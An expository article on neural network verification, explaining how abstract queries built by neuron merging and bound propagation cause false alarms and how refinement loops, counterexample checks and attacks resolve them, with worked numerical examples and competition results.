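# Tightening abstract queries in neural network verification: how sharper approximations reduce false alarms

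## What an abstract query is and why it raises false alarms

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves on every input in some region. Unlike a test, which covers one input at a time, a verifier covers a continuum of inputs at once and returns either a proof or a violating input. Some requirements are too hard to state mathematically for this to work. In the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) observes that writing down mathematically when a picture shows a dog is hopelessly difficult, and that anyone who managed it would probably not need the network. It is much easier to state that a small change to the picture should not change its classification, or that a credit decision should ignore a sensitive attribute.

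Proofs of this kind take a lot of computation, so many verifiers solve an easier problem, called an abstract query. It is designed so that if it has no violations, neither does the original network. However, it can produce false alarms, which are inputs that violate the property in the abstract query but not in the original network.

### Networks, queries and answers

A feed-forward network is a stack of layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the result. The usual choice in verification is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, Bollig gives a network with three hidden neurons, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂), that outputs the larger of its two inputs.

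A verification query is a triple (N, P, Q), where N is the network, P is a set of constraints on the input, and Q describes an output the user does not want. The verifier checks whether some input allowed by P makes N produce an output satisfying Q. SAT means that such an input exists, and the verifier returns it as a counterexample. UNSAT means that none exists, so the network has the desired property. A sound verifier never reports that an unsafe network is safe, and a complete one always reaches a correct answer given enough time.

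Most properties can be reduced to a form in which the network has a single output y and Q is y > c for some constant c. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) illustrates this with a three-output network and the condition "y₂ > y₁ or y₂ > y₃". The reduction adds two neurons, t₁ = ReLU(y₂ − y₁) and t₂ = ReLU(y₂ − y₃), and a new output z = t₁ + t₂. Each t is positive exactly when its half of the condition holds, and otherwise zero, so z > 0 exactly when the whole condition holds. The extra neurons usually add negligibly to the network's size.

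Cohen, Elboher and colleagues (2022), in *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification*, call robustness queries the de facto standard of the field. In a local robustness query, the user picks an input x₀ and a radius δ, and asks whether every input within δ of x₀ gets the same class as x₀. For a given rival class, the single output is the rival's score minus the correct class's score, and c is 0, so a positive output means that the rival scores higher.

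### Why an exact answer costs so much

ReLUs make queries hard to decide. Sälzer and Lange proved in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) that deciding a query is NP-complete, repairing flaws in an earlier proof by Guy Katz and colleagues. NP-complete problems are the hardest among those whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and nobody knows how to solve them in polynomial time.

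If we know whether each ReLU is on (its input is zero or more) or off, we can replace it with a linear equation and a linear inequality. The whole query then becomes a linear program, which standard algorithms solve in polynomial time. But we still have to find the right on/off pattern among the 2ᵏ that k ReLUs allow. ACAS Xu, a common benchmark, is a family of 45 small networks for airborne collision avoidance. Each network has 300 hidden neurons, which makes about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns.

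Sälzer and Lange showed that the problem is as hard as others in its class by translating 3SAT into queries. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list of three-part clauses. The network's inputs stand for the truth values, so they have to be 0 or 1, but linear constraints that allow both 0 and 1 also allow everything in between. Sälzer and Lange therefore used a gadget of two ReLUs that computes |x − ½| − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1, and Q constrains this value to be zero. The gadget in the earlier proof also gave zero at some points in between. The problem remains hard even for networks with one layer and one output.

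Restricting the number of inputs helps less than one might expect. Naive enumeration can decide whether a network's output is ever positive, but it takes time with an exponent of (ℓ − 1)d for ℓ layers and d inputs. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) show in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that this is essentially optimal under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that 3SAT needs exponential time.

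The hardness of exact verification probably does not depend on finely tuned weights. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, studies networks with independent random noise added to every weight and bias. Unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems efficiently, which few researchers believe, no sound and complete verifier runs in expected polynomial time on every such network. This holds even with one hidden layer and noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005. The theorem concerns worst-case networks, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard. For those, the case for approximation is practical. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, describe exact encodings as too slow for large networks and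 over-approximating methods as more efficient.

### Two kinds of abstraction

An over-approximation is a description that covers everything the network can do and possibly more. It can simplify the network's structure or its values.

Structural abstraction shrinks the network by merging neurons. Elboher and colleagues merge neurons in the same layer and choose the new weights so that N(x) ≤ N'(x) for every x, where N is the original network and N' is the merged one. P and Q stay the same. The result is still a verification query and still needs a verifier.

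Value abstraction keeps every neuron but simplifies the set of values each can take. The crudest version records a range, which is a guaranteed lower and upper limit. A more precise version uses a relaxation, which replaces the activation function with simpler constraints that contain its graph. Practical tools often combine value abstraction with neuron merging. For instance, Cohen and colleagues run merged networks through Marabou, a complete verifier that computes its own ranges as it searches.

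With both kinds, UNSAT for the abstract query implies UNSAT for the original. For a merged network, if N'(x) ≤ c for every x in P, then N(x) ≤ N'(x) ≤ c for every x in P. For ranges, if an interval contains every output that N can produce on P, and nothing in the interval exceeds c, then no output of N on P exceeds c. Cohen and colleagues use this implication as their definition, so one query over-approximates another if and only if UNSAT for the first implies UNSAT for the second.

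The converse fails because N(x₀) can be anywhere at or below N'(x₀), so N'(x₀) > c does not imply N(x₀) > c. Elboher and colleagues give the example of an input where N(x₀) = 3 and N'(x₀) = 5. The merged network may be enough to prove that the output never exceeds 10, but it cannot prove that the output never exceeds 4, because x₀ violates the abstract query even though the original network is safe there. A SAT answer to an abstract query therefore gives only a candidate violation.

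### The running example

Cohen and colleagues use a network small enough to follow by hand. N has one input x, two hidden neurons and one output. The input weights are 10 and 1, the output weights are 3 and 4, and all biases are zero. For positive x both hidden neurons are on, so

N(x) = 3 · 10x + 4 · x = 34x.

To merge the two hidden neurons, take the larger input weight, 10, and add the output weights, 3 + 4 = 7. The merged network has one hidden neuron and computes, for positive x,

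N'(x) = 7 · 10x = 70x.

Now let P allow x between 20 and 21, and let Q be y > 800. The original query is UNSAT, since N is at most 34 · 21 = 714 on this region. A verifier working on the merged network finds x = 20 with N'(20) = 1400 and returns SAT. This is a false alarm, because N(20) = 680.

### Error against margin

Take any safe input x, meaning one with N(x) ≤ c. Two numbers describe its situation. The approximation error N'(x) − N(x) is the amount by which the merged network overshoots, and it is never negative. The safety margin c − N(x) is the distance between the true output and the forbidden zone. The input raises a false alarm when N'(x) > c, and subtracting N(x) from both sides gives

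N'(x) − N(x) > c − N(x).

So a safe input raises a false alarm exactly when the error at that input exceeds the margin. At x = 20, the error is 1400 − 680 = 720 and the margin is 800 − 680 = 120. At x = 21, the error rises to 756 and the margin falls to 86.

The abstract query is UNSAT only if the error stays within the margin at every point of P. In the example the error exceeds the margin at every point, since the merged network's output, 70x, exceeds 800 as soon as x passes about 11.4. On the region from 10 to 11, with the same c, the same merged network would have been enough to settle the query at once, because its output there never exceeds 770. Whether an approximation is good enough therefore depends on the query, and even an error of several hundred is harmless if the margin is larger.

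The same rule applies to ranges over the whole region. Let U be the computed upper limit on the output and M the true maximum over P. If the query is safe, the method fails to prove it exactly when the error, U − M, is greater than the margin, c − M. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives a small robustness query in which the rival's score minus the correct class's score is at most −0.3, so the network is robust there by a margin of 0.3. The paper's interval method computes an upper limit of 0.6, and the proof fails because the error is 0.9.

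The margin depends only on the network and the property, so changing the approximation does not change it. Tightening an abstract query means reducing the error or, for a merged network, raising c to offset any part of the error that occurs at every input.

### How ranges travel through a network

The interval method in the last example is interval bound propagation, the simplest form of bound propagation. It starts from the range of each input and computes a range for each neuron, layer by layer, up to the output. For N, the input range is [20, 21]. The first hidden neuron multiplies the input by 10, which gives [200, 210], and the second multiplies it by 1, which gives [20, 21]. Both ranges are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged. The output range is then [3 · 200 + 4 · 20, 3 · 210 + 4 · 21] = [680, 714]. For N', the range is [200, 210] for the single hidden neuron and [1400, 1470]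 for the output.

Since 714 is below 800, this one pass over N already proves the query, with no merging or search. That is peculiar to this example, where both ranges happen to be exact. Mao and colleagues note that non-negative weights make interval bounds exact. All the weights here are positive, so both hidden neurons reach their largest value at the same input, x = 21.

A negative weight breaks this agreement. If the second output weight is −4 instead of 4, the network computes 30x − 4x = 26x, and its true range on [20, 21] is [520, 546]. For the upper limit, interval bound propagation combines the largest value of the first neuron with the smallest value of the second, which gives 3 · 210 − 4 · 20 = 550. For the lower limit it does the reverse, which gives 3 · 200 − 4 · 21 = 516. No single input produces either combination, because both neurons depend on the same x, and the method does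 not account for this.

Mao and colleagues write the general rule in terms of a centre and a radius. A linear layer with weight matrix W and bias b sends a box with centre m and radius r to one with centre Wm + b and radius |W|r, where |W| is W with every minus sign removed. A ReLU applies to the two ends of each range separately. Removing the signs at each layer loses information because terms of opposite sign can no longer cancel. For a chain of purely linear layers, the true radius comes from multiplying the matrices first and then removing the signs.

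### Where the error outgrows the margin

A larger input region can make false alarms more likely. The true maximum over it is at least as high, so the smallest margin is no larger. With ranges, the error also grows, because in a linear network the computed radius, the true radius and the gap between them all scale with the input radius. Widening the input of the altered example from [20, 21] to [15, 26] raises the overshoot at the upper end from 4 to 44. In a merged network, the error at a given input does not depend on P, so a larger region matters only because it adds inputs, which may have larger errors or smaller margins.

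The error compounds with depth because each layer starts from the inflated ranges of the one before. In *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again*, Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024) call this the "wrapping effect", a term from numerical analysis. They calculate its size for linear networks whose layers are random orthogonal maps (rotations and reflections, which preserve lengths), chosen because the calculation is tractable. With n neurons per layer, the tightest box around the true output is about √(2n/π) times as wide as the input box, however many layers there are, but intervals computed layer by layer widen by that factor at every layer. For five layers of 100 neurons, the tightest box is roughly 8 times as wide as the input box, and the computed one is roughly 32,000 times as wide.

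Measurements on trained networks also show that intervals can be far too wide, but the excess depends a good deal on how the network was trained. Mao and colleagues define tightness as the ratio of the true radius to the interval radius, so that 1 means exact; the altered example has a tightness of 13/17, or about 0.76. They prove that in linear networks with freshly initialised random weights, tightness falls polynomially with width and exponentially with depth, and they observe the same pattern in ReLU networks. They then trained a four-layer image classifier in several ways on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, with pixel changes of up to 2/255. After adversarial training, which feeds the network the worst perturbed images that a search can find, tightness was 0.001, meaning the intervals were about a thousand times too wide. After training that used interval bounds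 directly, it was 0.803. The second network classified 63.0 per cent of test images correctly, against 81.2 per cent for the first; so far, getting tight intervals has meant accepting lower accuracy.

Merging compounds with depth too. An inflated neuron value feeds the next layer, where merged weights inflate it again.

Under this condition, a smaller margin means that a smaller error is enough to raise an alarm. In a robustness query, the margin is the amount by which the correct class's score exceeds its rival's. Inputs near a decision boundary have a small margin, and enlarging δ until the region almost touches the boundary leaves some inputs in the region with almost none. If an input in P has no margin, any error at that input raises an alarm.

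### The refinement loop

False alarms can have worse consequences than an "unknown" result. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) uses them to refine the abstraction. Researchers in model checking, the automated verification of hardware and software, used CEGAR long before anyone applied it to neural networks. The version by Elboher and colleagues works as follows.

1. Merge neurons of N to obtain a smaller network N' with N(x) ≤ N'(x) for every x.
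2. Run a verifier on (N', P, Q). If the answer is UNSAT, stop and return UNSAT for the original query.
3. If the answer is SAT, take the input x₀ that the verifier returned and compute N(x₀). If N(x₀) > c, stop and return SAT with x₀ as a genuine counterexample.
4. Otherwise the alarm is false. Use x₀ to choose a merged neuron, split it, and go back to step 2 with the new network.

Each split lowers the merged network's output or leaves it unchanged, but never takes it below the output of N. Only finitely many splits are possible, and after the last one the network is equivalent to N, so no false alarm is possible. The loop therefore ends, provided the verifier inside it always terminates.

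The loop does badly on the running example. The first round returns x = 20, the check gives N(20) = 680, and the only available split restores N itself. The second round returns UNSAT, so the loop ends up verifying the original network after an extra round.

Merging the network more heavily makes each round faster, but the merged network overshoots by more, so it tends to produce more false alarms and need more rounds. Cohen and colleagues warn that in extreme cases the rounds together take longer than verifying N directly.

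Elboher and colleagues compared two starting points on ACAS Xu. The first merged neurons as far as the method allows, leaving at most four in each hidden layer. The second stopped merging as soon as one of a set of sample inputs began to violate the property. They expected the second to be faster, but the first almost always was. They tentatively suggest that the coarse queries were so easy for the verifier that the additional rounds added little time.

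The saving in size was still modest. In the drastic runs, the network finally used to settle the query had 268.8 neurons on average, 13 per cent fewer than the original's 310. Those runs began with no more than 24 hidden neurons, so on average they added well over two hundred by splitting before the error was within the margin or a real counterexample was found.

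## Checking an alarm and finding its cause

When a verifier returns SAT for an abstract query, the user has an input x₀ that violates the property in the abstraction. To check whether x₀ also violates it in the original network N, the user computes N(x₀) with one forward pass and confirms that x₀ satisfies P and N(x₀) satisfies Q. If both hold, the original network is unsafe, however rough the abstraction.

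A verifier that skips this check can lose many points at VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers. A correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses 150. In 2026 a new tool called Agate had a bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples, which made them invalid. A forward pass on each counterexample would have exposed the bug. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 955 of Agate's answers as incorrect or missing a counterexample, and the tool finished with a score of zero.

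If x₀ is a false alarm, the original query may still be SAT, because another input in P may be a real violation. In the running example, N(x) = 34x and the merged network computes 70x on [20, 21]. If c is lowered from 800 to 700, the verifier can still return x = 20, where N outputs a safe 680, but N(21) = 714 is a real violation. The second step therefore searches near x₀ for a real violation with an adversarial attack, which changes the input step by step to push the output towards Q. In this example, the attack only has to increase x.

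If the attack fails too, the user should record the query as undecided, because the alarm showed only that the abstraction has a violation and the attack tried only finitely many inputs. The verifier in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) takes a similar approach. When its bounds are inconclusive, a closer check confirms a counterexample on the real network, proves that there is none, or defers the case for further splitting.

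### Searching for a real violation

The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from an input in P and computes how the output responds to a small change in each coordinate. It then moves every coordinate a fixed step in the direction that brings the output closer to a violation, and moves any coordinate that has passed its limit in P back to that limit. It repeats this for a set number of steps, then starts again from another point.

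When Q is y > c, PGD searches for an input that raises y. Properties with several outputs need a different target. *CLEVEREST* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) considers networks that are safe when every output stays above its own limit. It multiplies the amounts by which the outputs exceed their limits, counting any output that doesn't as zero, and the attack searches for an input that makes the product zero. The product is zero exactly when at least one output fails to stay above its limit.

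PGD normally starts from random points, but the spurious solution behind a false alarm is also a sensible starting point. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search* describes a verifier that looks for real counterexamples by running gradient descent from the spurious solutions of its linear programs.

Even a simple attack finds most of the violations that the best tools find. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant in VNN-COMP 2026, looks for violations only with PGD. Ladner and colleagues report 1,007 SAT answers for SuperSimple and 1,182 for the winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with case splitting. The gap is much larger for UNSAT answers, with 544 for SuperSimple and 1,982 for α,β-CROWN.

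A failed attack does not prove that no violation exists. The α,β-CROWN team contributed SoundnessBench, a benchmark in which some queries contain violations designed to be hard for PGD to find. Another entrant, SobolBox, answers UNSAT when the range of outputs it finds by sampling and optimisation contains no violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

### When the verifier returns only a bound

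Bound propagation produces a number and not an input. If the computed lower limit on the safety margin c − N(x) is negative, the proof has failed, but there is nothing yet to run through the network. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, recover a candidate from the calculation itself. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN bound the margin from below by a linear function of the inputs:

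c − N(x) ≥ w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b for every x in P.

If P is a box, meaning that each input has its own interval, we can minimise the right-hand side one term at a time. We set xₖ to the lower end of its interval if the coefficient wₖ is positive or zero, and to the upper end if wₖ is negative.

For example, let x₁ and x₂ each lie in [−1, 1], and let N be the sum of three ReLUs with these inputs:

- A = 8 + 5x₁ + 5x₂, with range [−2, 18]
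- B = 2x₁ + 2x₂, with range [−4, 4]
- C = 20 + 10x₁ − 10x₂, with range [0, 40]

Let Q be y > 49.5. C is never negative, so its ReLU leaves it unchanged. A and B are unstable, meaning that their ranges lie on both sides of zero. The standard relaxation bounds the ReLU of an unstable neuron with range [l, u] from above by the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). For A this line is 0.9A + 1.8, and for B it is 0.5B + 2. Adding the three neurons gives N(x) ≤ 31 + 15.5x₁ − 4.5x₂, and so

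49.5 − N(x) ≥ 18.5 − 15.5x₁ + 4.5x₂.

The coefficient of x₁ is negative and the coefficient of x₂ is positive, so we take x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1. The lower bound at this point is −1.5, so the proof fails, and (1, −1) is the candidate. A forward pass gives N(1, −1) = 8 + 0 + 40 = 48, which is safe by 1.5, so the alarm is false.

Finding the candidate takes almost no extra computation, because bound propagation has already computed the coefficients. A linear-programming solver could instead find the worst point for the relaxed network as a whole, which may be different. Li and colleagues reject this as too slow for verifiers that process thousands of cases in parallel on a GPU, since these solvers typically run on the CPU.

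### Finding the approximation responsible

Comparing the exact and abstract values of each neuron at that input shows the source of a false alarm. In the example, the relaxed output at (1, −1) is 51 and the true output is 48, an error of 3.

| Neuron | Input to the ReLU | Exact output | Relaxed output | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

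The next step is to restore the exact ReLUs one at a time. With the exact ReLU for A, the output at (1, −1) falls from 51 to 50, which is still above 49.5. With the exact ReLU for B instead, it falls to 49 and the alarm disappears. Restoring B also settles the whole query, because the output then stays at or below 49 throughout the box. Often, though, removing one false alarm leaves others, so the verifier has to run again.

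A and B come from an example by Li and colleagues showing that the width of a neuron's range is a poor guide to how much error the neuron contributes. A's range is 20 wide and B's is only 8, yet B contributes twice as much error. The gap between the line and the ReLU is largest when the input is zero, and there is no gap at either end of the range, so the error depends on where in the range the false alarm falls.

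In a deeper network, a gap affects the output through all the layers after it. Li and colleagues therefore multiply each gap by the neuron's coefficient in the linear bound. They count only gaps below the upper line, because α,β-CROWN can already adjust the lower line. They advise against using the real network's gradient as the multiplier, because that gradient is zero for any ReLU that is off, even if the relaxation is loose there.

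They tested these scores for choosing which neuron to split on, using image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. On a deep network, the search needed 8 branches on average with their scores and 310,939 with gradients. Measuring the gaps at the centre of the input region instead of at the false alarm raised the average from 8 to 11 on the deep network and from 52,884 to 79,847 on a wide one. So the false alarm helps to locate the error, but the choice of multiplier mattered far more. On the wide network, the method had a lower median time than an established heuristic (3.0 seconds against 4.4), but a few very hard queries made its mean time higher (30.9 seconds against 25.2).

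The same comparison works for merged neurons. In the running example at x = 20, the two original neurons have the values 200 and 20, but the merged network in effect uses 200 for both. The whole error, 4 · 180 = 720, comes from the second neuron, which has an output weight of 4. A large error at a merged neuron whose original neurons have very different values suggests a bad merge, and undoing it should remove the alarm.

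Large gaps in later layers may instead come from loose bounds in earlier ones. A neuron with an input of 0 and a computed range of [−4, 4] has a gap of 2, as B does. If its true range were [−1, 1], the gap would be only 0.5, so most of the error would come from the range rather than the relaxation. One can test for this by recomputing the range more precisely and checking whether the gap shrinks.

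The output bound can be too high even when every neuron's range is exact. This happened with the altered network 30x − 4x, where the interval method treated correlated neurons as independent. Tightening either range cannot help there, but a bound that keeps both neurons as functions of x gives 26x, which is exact.

Restoring the approximations one at a time requires a separate run of the abstract query for each, which is impractical in a network with thousands of neurons. It makes sense to start with the largest weighted gaps, or to restore several neurons together. Gokavarapu proposes the second option, restoring exact ReLU behaviour for a selected group of unstable neurons. This is sound because it adds only constraints that the real network already satisfies.

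### Attacks inside the refinement loop

In the CEGAR loop of Elboher and colleagues, a complete verifier must check every merged network, including early ones so coarse that a violation is easy to find. Zhao and colleagues observed that an attack could find these violations much faster. Their tool runs PGD on the merged network at the start of each round. If PGD finds a violation, the tool checks it on N and reports SAT if it is real. Otherwise, it refines the network and attacks again. The tool calls the verifier only when the attack finds nothing, so the verifier still proves every UNSAT answer.

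The tool also uses attacks to choose the starting network. It attacks the network after every merge, stops merging when an attack finds a violation, and keeps the network from just before that merge.

Zhao and colleagues compared their tool, CLEVEREST, with the original on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of three hours per query. The first set had 90 UNSAT queries about whether the networks advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far away. CLEVEREST solved 62 and the original tool 41. On the queries that both solved, the mean time fell by 42 per cent, from 3,584 seconds to 2,076.

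The difference in solved queries overstates the gain in speed. On 28 queries, the verifier inside the original tool wrongly reported UNSAT for a merged network that had a violation, and these do not count as solved. Changing only the starting network avoided these errors and raised the number solved from 41 to 55. Adding attacks to the loop itself raised it to 62.

An attack took 0.26 seconds on average, while the verifier calls that attacks could replace took about 1,007 seconds each. Verifier calls fell from 2.24 per query to 1.00, but they cannot fall further on UNSAT queries, because an attack cannot prove that there are no violations. The remaining call is on the most refined network, so it may well be the slowest.

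On a second set of 900 robustness queries, nearly all of them SAT, CLEVEREST solved 877. A version with the same starting networks but no attacks in the loop solved 860, and was on average 29.5 times slower on the queries that both solved. Much of this gain probably comes from attacking the original network, N, before verifying it. The procedure for choosing a starting network first attacks N and leaves it unmerged if the attack finds a violation. CLEVEREST then attacks N again and can report the violation at once, while the other version passes all of N to the verifier.

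These running times are out of date. In VNN-COMP 2026, three tools decided all 186 queries in a different set on the same 45 networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per query. All three ran on GPUs and combined bounds with case splitting.

### Rounding and tolerances

A verifier and a deployed network can compute slightly different outputs for the same input. Computers store numbers with finite precision, so the result depends on the order of the operations, the software and the hardware. A counterexample close to the limit can therefore satisfy Q in the verifier but not in the deployed network. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that some tools omitted outputs or supplied ones that differed from those of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks. The organisers discarded all the supplied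 outputs and recomputed them from the inputs.

Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by no more than a small tolerance, but this can change the answer to the query. Suppose N(x) = 34x, P allows x between 20 and 21, and Q is y > 714. The query is UNSAT because the largest output is 714, at x = 21. If we tolerate an error of 0.0001 in the input, x = 21.0001 becomes a counterexample with an output of 714.0034. One verifier could then prove the property while another returned this input, and both would count as correct.

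The 2026 rules allow no tolerance on the input. The organisers run each counterexample through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime on a CPU. If the output misses Q by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the organisers do not use it to penalise tools that answered UNSAT. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this does not fully solve the problem, because the reference run is also subject to rounding.

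For a deployed network, the forward pass should use the same software, precision and hardware as the deployment. If the violation is tiny, it is worth continuing the attack from that input to look for a larger one, because rounding differences that would erase a violation of 10⁻⁷ will usually not erase one of 0.1. If the attack finds nothing larger, the user should record the size of the violation along with the answer. Rounding can also cause a false UNSAT, which this check cannot detect because there is no input to run.

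## Merging neurons and undoing the merges

In the running example, the merged neuron takes the larger input weight and the sum of the output weights. This works because both output weights are positive. In the altered network, which computes 30x − 4x = 26x, the second output weight is −4, so the same rule gives an output weight of 3 − 4 = −1. The merged network then computes −10x, far below the real output, so an UNSAT result for it would prove nothing about the original. Before merging two neurons, a tool has to determine whether a higher value in each of them raises or lowers the network's output.

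### Sorting neurons by their effect

In a deep network, a neuron often raises the output along one path and lowers it along another. CEGAR-NN, the tool of Elboher and colleagues, deals with this by copying neurons before merging any.

The method first replaces each hidden neuron with two copies that keep all the incoming weights, so both always have the same value as the original. One copy keeps the positive outgoing weights and the other keeps the negative ones, so together they pass on exactly what the original did.

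The second step works backwards from the output. A neuron is increasing if raising its value never lowers the output, and decreasing if raising it never raises the output. The output neuron is increasing. Once every neuron in a layer has a label, CEGAR-NN again splits each neuron in the preceding layer, so that one copy connects only to increasing neurons and the other only to decreasing ones, which leaves four classes of neurons.

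| Outgoing weights | Neurons they lead to | Effect of the neuron | Incoming weights after a merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Increasing | Increasing | Larger of the two |
| Positive | Decreasing | Decreasing | Smaller of the two |
| Negative | Decreasing | Increasing | Larger of the two |
| Negative | Increasing | Decreasing | Smaller of the two |

Some neurons need fewer than four copies. For example, a neuron with outgoing weights of 2 and −1 to increasing neurons and 4 to a decreasing neuron needs three. In the worst case, the number of hidden neurons quadruples, so an ACAS Xu network would grow from 300 to 1,200 before any merging starts.

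### Why the output never falls

CEGAR-NN merges two neurons only if they are in the same layer and the same class. For each neuron in the previous layer, the merged neuron takes the larger or smaller of the two incoming weights, as the table shows. Each of its outgoing weights is the sum of the two it replaces.

To see why this is sound, suppose two increasing neurons have positive outgoing weights and receive only nonnegative values from the previous layer. The merged neuron uses the larger of their two weights for each input, so its weighted sum is at least as large as either original's. ReLU preserves order, so the merged neuron's value t is also at least as large as the original values v and v′. A neuron in the next layer that used to receive av + a′v′ now receives (a + a′)t, which is at least as much. The way the tool formed the classes ensures that this neuron is increasing, so the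 output cannot fall. For decreasing neurons, the merged value is too low instead of too high, which cannot lower the output either.

The argument holds only if the incoming values are non-negative. ReLU outputs always are, but the network's own inputs may not be. If an input is −1 and the two weights are 1 and 4, the larger weight gives −4, which is less than the −1 from the smaller weight. When P sets a lower limit on each input, measuring the input from that limit and adjusting the biases to compensate avoids the problem.

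Elboher and colleagues illustrate merging with three neurons of the same class and two non-negative inputs:

- v₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂)
- v₂ = ReLU(4x₁ − x₂)
- v₃ = ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂)

The outgoing weights of v₁ and v₂ add up to 8, and that of v₃ is 4. Merging v₁ and v₂ gives an output of 8 · ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) + 4 · ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂). Merging v₃ as well gives 12 · ReLU(4x₁ − x₂). The merged neuron always equals v₂, because v₂ has the largest weight for both inputs, so all the error comes from v₁ and v₃. A merged neuron can also exceed every neuron it replaces. For example, merging v₁ and v₃ alone would give ReLU(2x₁ − 2x₂).

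### Choosing what to merge and what to split

CEGAR-NN starts either by merging neurons to saturation, which leaves at most one neuron of each class per layer, or by using the guided version described earlier, which stops merging once a sample input violates the property.

The guided version also chooses which pair of neurons to merge next. For each pair, it finds the largest difference between matching incoming weights, then merges the pair with the smallest such difference. In the example, the largest difference is 3 for v₁ and v₂, 2 for v₂ and v₃, and 1 for v₁ and v₃, so it merges v₁ and v₃ first.

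After a false alarm, the tool has to pick an original neuron to split off. It scores each one by multiplying the largest difference between its incoming weights and those of the merged neuron by the difference between the two neurons' values at the false alarm. Suppose all three neurons have merged and the false alarm is x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0. The original neurons' values are 1, 4 and 2, and the merged neuron's value is 4.

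- v₁ scores 3 · 3 = 9.
- v₂ scores 0, because its weights and value match the merged neuron's.
- v₃ scores 2 · 2 = 4.

The tool therefore splits off v₁ and leaves v₂ and v₃ together.

This score ignores the outgoing weight, which determines how much of a neuron's error reaches the output. If v₁ had an outgoing weight of 2, it would account for 2 · 3 = 6 of the overshoot and v₃ for 4 · 2 = 8, yet v₁ would still score higher. Li and colleagues found that the choice of multiplier made a very large difference when they scored relaxed neurons, so including the outgoing weight in the score for merged neurons might well improve it.

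### CEGAR-NN against plain Marabou

Elboher and colleagues compared Marabou with and without merging on ACAS Xu, with a limit of 20 hours per query. They merged neurons until no more merges were possible. Their first 90 queries tested two properties on each of the 45 networks. CEGAR-NN, the version with merging, solved 58 of them, while plain Marabou solved 35. On the queries that both solved, merging cut the median time from 63,671 seconds (nearly 18 hours) to 1,045 seconds (about 17 minutes).

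In this comparison, the merged networks that settled the queries averaged 385 neurons, more than the 310 in the originals. Elboher and colleagues suggest that these networks were still easier to verify because many of the original neurons remained merged. The count of 58 is somewhat uncertain because Zhao and colleagues later found that the tool gave wrong UNSAT answers.

The second set contained 900 robustness queries with a radius of 0.1. Plain Marabou solved 893 of them, including all 805 that CEGAR-NN solved, so merging left 88 more queries unsolved. But on those 805, the median time fell from 15.07 seconds with Marabou to 0.026 with CEGAR-NN, and the final merged networks had only 104.4 neurons on average.

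The choice of inputs partly explains the very fast answers. Elboher and colleagues picked inputs for which the network's top advisory was far ahead of the second-best, so the safety margin was often larger than the error introduced by heavy merging. When it was not, the tool had to keep splitting neurons in a network that can grow to four times its original size. Merging thus saved about 15 seconds on a typical query, but sometimes made the tool run for 20 hours without finding an answer.

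### Two copies and a second way to remove a neuron

Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022), in *Abstraction and Refinement*, attribute much of this overhead to the fourfold copying. Their tool, NARv, makes at most two copies of each neuron. One copy keeps every connection through which a higher value raises the output, which means those with positive weights to increasing neurons or negative weights to decreasing ones. The other copy keeps the rest. The neuron with outgoing weights of 2, −1 and 4 therefore needs two copies instead of three.

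Merging remains sound with these larger classes. Two increasing neurons can each have both positive and negative outgoing weights, but their weights to any given neuron in the next layer have the same sign, which is all the proof requires.

NARv can also remove a neuron without merging it. Its Freeze operation replaces an increasing neuron with the upper limit of its range, or a decreasing neuron with its lower limit. Either change can only raise the output. The neuron is now a constant, so the tool adds its contribution to the biases of the next layer and deletes it.

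In an example by Liu and colleagues, the network computes 2v₁ + v₂, where

- v₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 1)
- v₂ = ReLU(4x₁ − 3x₂ + 2)

At x₁ = x₂ = 1, v₁ is 1 and v₂ is 3, so the true output is 5. Merging uses the larger weights and bias, which gives 3 · ReLU(4x₁ − x₂ + 2), or 15. If v₁ has the range [0, 2], freezing it at its upper bound gives 2 · 2 + v₂, or 7. Both operations remove one neuron, but merging exceeds the true output by 10 and freezing exceeds it by 2.

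The merge does badly because the two neurons have very different weights. Freezing avoids that problem, but its error depends on the width of the neuron's range, which in turn depends on P. Freezing v₁ adds at most 4 to the output here, because v₁ varies by at most 2 and has an outgoing weight of 2. Over a larger input region, the range would usually be wider and the error from freezing larger, but the merge's error at each input would not change.

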